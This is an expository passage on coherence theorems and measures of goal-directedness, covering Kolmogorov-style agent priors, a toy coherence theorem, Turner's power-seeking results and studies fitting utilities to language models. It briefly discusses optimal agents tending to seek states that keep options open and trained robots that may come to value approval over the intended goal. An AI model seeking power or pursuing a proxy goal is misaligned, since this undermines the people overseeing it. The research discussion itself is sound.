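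Shah objected that the best model depends on what the observer knows. Some of Shah's relatives understand their laptops best by treating them as if they had aims, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's second version of the proposal avoids this dependence by comparing the lengths of the shortest computer programs that make the same predictions. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, although the constant may be large.

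Suppose the twitching robot follows a list of 100 coin tosses, which takes about 100 bits to write down. A program that predicts the robot from its utility function must include the same list in that function, plus a planning procedure. If the planner takes 50 bits, the total is about 150. Now suppose another robot drives to its charger from any of 200 places, choosing one of four directions at each. A table of its moves takes 400 bits. The charger's location takes about 8 bits, so a program that uses the same planner with the charger as its goal takes only about 58, assuming that both programs already have the map.

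Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Each description gets a prior probability, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent, based on its behaviour alone. They demonstrated the method on objects moving around a small grid.

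If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the twitching robot is about $2^{50}$ times as likely to be a device as an agent. The robot that finds its charger is more likely to be an agent, by a much larger factor. These results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. If the possible devices included a short program for finding chargers that made no reference to a goal, the charger robot's behaviour would no longer be strong evidence of agency.

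Physical size also limits which policies a machine can follow. A cleaning robot whose policy had no pattern would need a separate entry for every history. There are $4^{100}$ histories of 100 steps, about $10^{60}$, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So real machines must follow policies with short descriptions, but this doesn't exclude the twitching robot, whose list has only 100 entries.

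### Utility that depends only on the final state

Restricting what the utility function may depend on is another way to make the claim rule out some behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) does this by giving value only to the state at the end of the run, in a deterministic world where the agent always sees the current state.

Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms, the kitchen, the hall and the study, in one step, or stay where it is. It always stays. If this is optimal, ending in the kitchen must be worth at least as much as ending in the hall, because the robot could have moved from the kitchen to the hall. By the same reasoning, ending in the hall must be worth at least as much as ending in the kitchen. The same applies to the study, so always staying is optimal only if the robot values ending in each room equally.

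The general proof works backwards from the final step. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state reachable from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose that at some step the policy picks X over Y from one state and Y over X from another. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other policy is optimal for some assignment of values that aren't all equal.

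The theorem allows most behaviour in the three rooms. A rule for the last step assigns a destination to each room, which gives $3^3 = 27$ rules. Six of these assign a different destination to each room, and they are optimal only if all three rooms have equal value. Under each of the other 21, the robot never ends in some room, so the rule is optimal if that room is worth 0 and the others 1. Earlier moves don't matter, since the robot can reach any room at the last step. They would matter in a larger building where it had to start early to arrive in time.

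Wentworth and Lorell stress that the theorem depends on giving no reward before the end. If earlier rewards can be chosen freely, one can reward the agent at each step for doing whatever it does, and every policy becomes optimal again. In their view, coherence matters for agents that try to affect things far away in time or space. If an agent that behaves incoherently in this sense maximises anything, it must be something close to its own actions.

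The restriction also disappears if the final state contains a complete record of the run. Records only grow, so each one can be reached from only one earlier record. The robot therefore never faces the same two options from different starting states, and it can't choose between them inconsistently. So utility functions restrict behaviour only by ignoring some differences between histories. Markov rewards also restrict behaviour this way, but less. Suppose the robot can see which room it is in, its reward depends only on the room and its latest action, and it discounts future rewards over an endless run. Then it can't get more total discounted reward by varying its action between visits to a room than by always taking the best fixed action for each room.

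The theorem is a toy, as its title states. The proof fails when the agent is unsure of the current state, as it normally is in the general setting of histories and percepts. The proof also assumes that final states have values, whereas coherence theorems usually try to derive values from preferences. The theorem does extend to nearly optimal agents. If staying put always comes within 0.1 of the best achievable value, the values of the three rooms can differ by at most 0.1.

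### Adding a premise about typical goals or training

Even if strange utility functions exist, they might be rare. Alex Turner has proved that, for most reward functions of certain kinds, a far-sighted optimal agent moves towards parts of the world from which it can reach more final states. Suppose one door leads to a single final room and another leads to three, and each room's value is drawn independently from the same distribution. The best room is behind the second door three times out of four. Turner's result would explain why agents with very different goals might all keep their options open.

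The result changes if values are assigned to whole histories. In a deterministic world, a robot with two actions and ten steps left has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, histories behind either door, even if it can end up in fewer rooms behind one door than the other. If each history gets its own random value, the best one is equally likely to be behind either door. So a claim about what most utility functions imply depends heavily on whether those functions are defined over states or histories.

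Another argument is that training should remove any preference for circular histories, just as natural selection removes animals that waste energy. Developers grade AI systems on results, and a policy that keeps returning to where it started wastes time and scores badly. On this view, a circular trader might be maximising some utility function, but this does not matter because no realistic process would produce one.

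This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, and current training methods that reward correct final answers strengthen it. But it adds a premise about where agents come from that doesn't follow from the axioms. An argument for danger then needs both a reason to think that the system cares about outcomes and a reason to think that a capable system of that sort is dangerous.

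Training also leaves open many possibilities for what an agent values. Suppose a caretaker rewards the cleaning robot whenever the floor is tidy at the end of the day. Training removes robots that leave a mess, but those that remain may value tidy floors, the caretaker's approval, or a fixed cleaning routine, all of which fit the same record. They would behave differently in a house where the routine doesn't produce a tidy floor.

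### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of whether a system maximises a utility function with the question of how well the function predicts it. For a given function, they consider agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. In a single decision, such an agent chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

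$$e^{\beta Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected utility of the action. When $\beta$ is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action almost every time. The measure uses the value of $\beta$ that predicts the system best, and compares its predictions with those of a uniformly random guess.

Suppose a robot learns which of two rooms is dirty and then enters one of them, and the utility function gives 1 for entering the dirty room. A robot that always enters the dirty room scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A robot that enters it 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that enters it half the time scores 0.

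The function $u^\pi$ from the start of this section gives every deterministic policy the full score, because it predicts each action perfectly. A high score is therefore informative only if the researcher has limited the candidate functions in advance. In MacDermott and colleagues' method, the researcher does this by choosing either a set of functions or the variables that utility may depend on. If utility may depend only on whether the robot ends up in the dirty room, a robot that follows a list of random turns scores about 0, because its turns have nothing to do with the dirt.

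In small gridworld experiments, the measure fell as MacDermott and colleagues mixed random moves into an optimal policy, and it was lower for easy goals than for hard ones. This makes sense because many actions satisfy an easy goal, so knowing the goal gives little help in predicting which one the agent will take.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Similar tests now exist for language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, showed models two at a time and asked which they preferred. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers treated the utility of each event as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

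$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time.

A system can fail this test. One that answered by tossing coins would have circular preferences among three events a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, preferences among three events were circular less than 1% of the time. Larger models also fitted the utility model better. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the event with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

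In some cases the order of the options affects a model's answer more than the events do, which complicates these results. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks option A therefore chooses each event exactly half the time, so the fitted utilities represent it as indifferent between all of them. This model is almost identical to Shah's agent that picks any action starting with "A", and a utility function over histories could represent it as always preferring to pick A.

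The fitted utilities are functions of events that the model reads about, not of the model's own history, which in each trial consists of a prompt and an answer. The model never brings about or observes most of these events, and the fitted function ignores the wording of the prompt and the position of the options. Restricting the function in this way means that some behaviour would fail the test, but also that a good fit is weak evidence about how the same model would act over a long task.

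*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests behaviour more directly, by comparing how well models pursue a goal with how well they could if they fully used their capabilities. The goal required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan, and the researchers estimated each model's capabilities from smaller tasks. For example, a robot that measures blocks correctly 90% of the time and stacks them correctly 90% of the time should manage both about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. Most of the models fell short in this way, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

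*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures models' errors over repeated runs of the same tasks and divides the error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. It calls the share due to variance "incoherence". A robot that always stops 3 centimetres to the left of its charger has an incoherence of 0. One that stops 3 centimetres to the left or right with equal probability has the same average squared error but an incoherence of 100%.

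The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. A model can rank events consistently when asked about them and still act erratically over a hundred steps, because small random differences early in a task can change what it does later. The robot that always stops to the left is the easier one to describe as pursuing a mistaken goal, since a single wrong charger location predicts everything it does.
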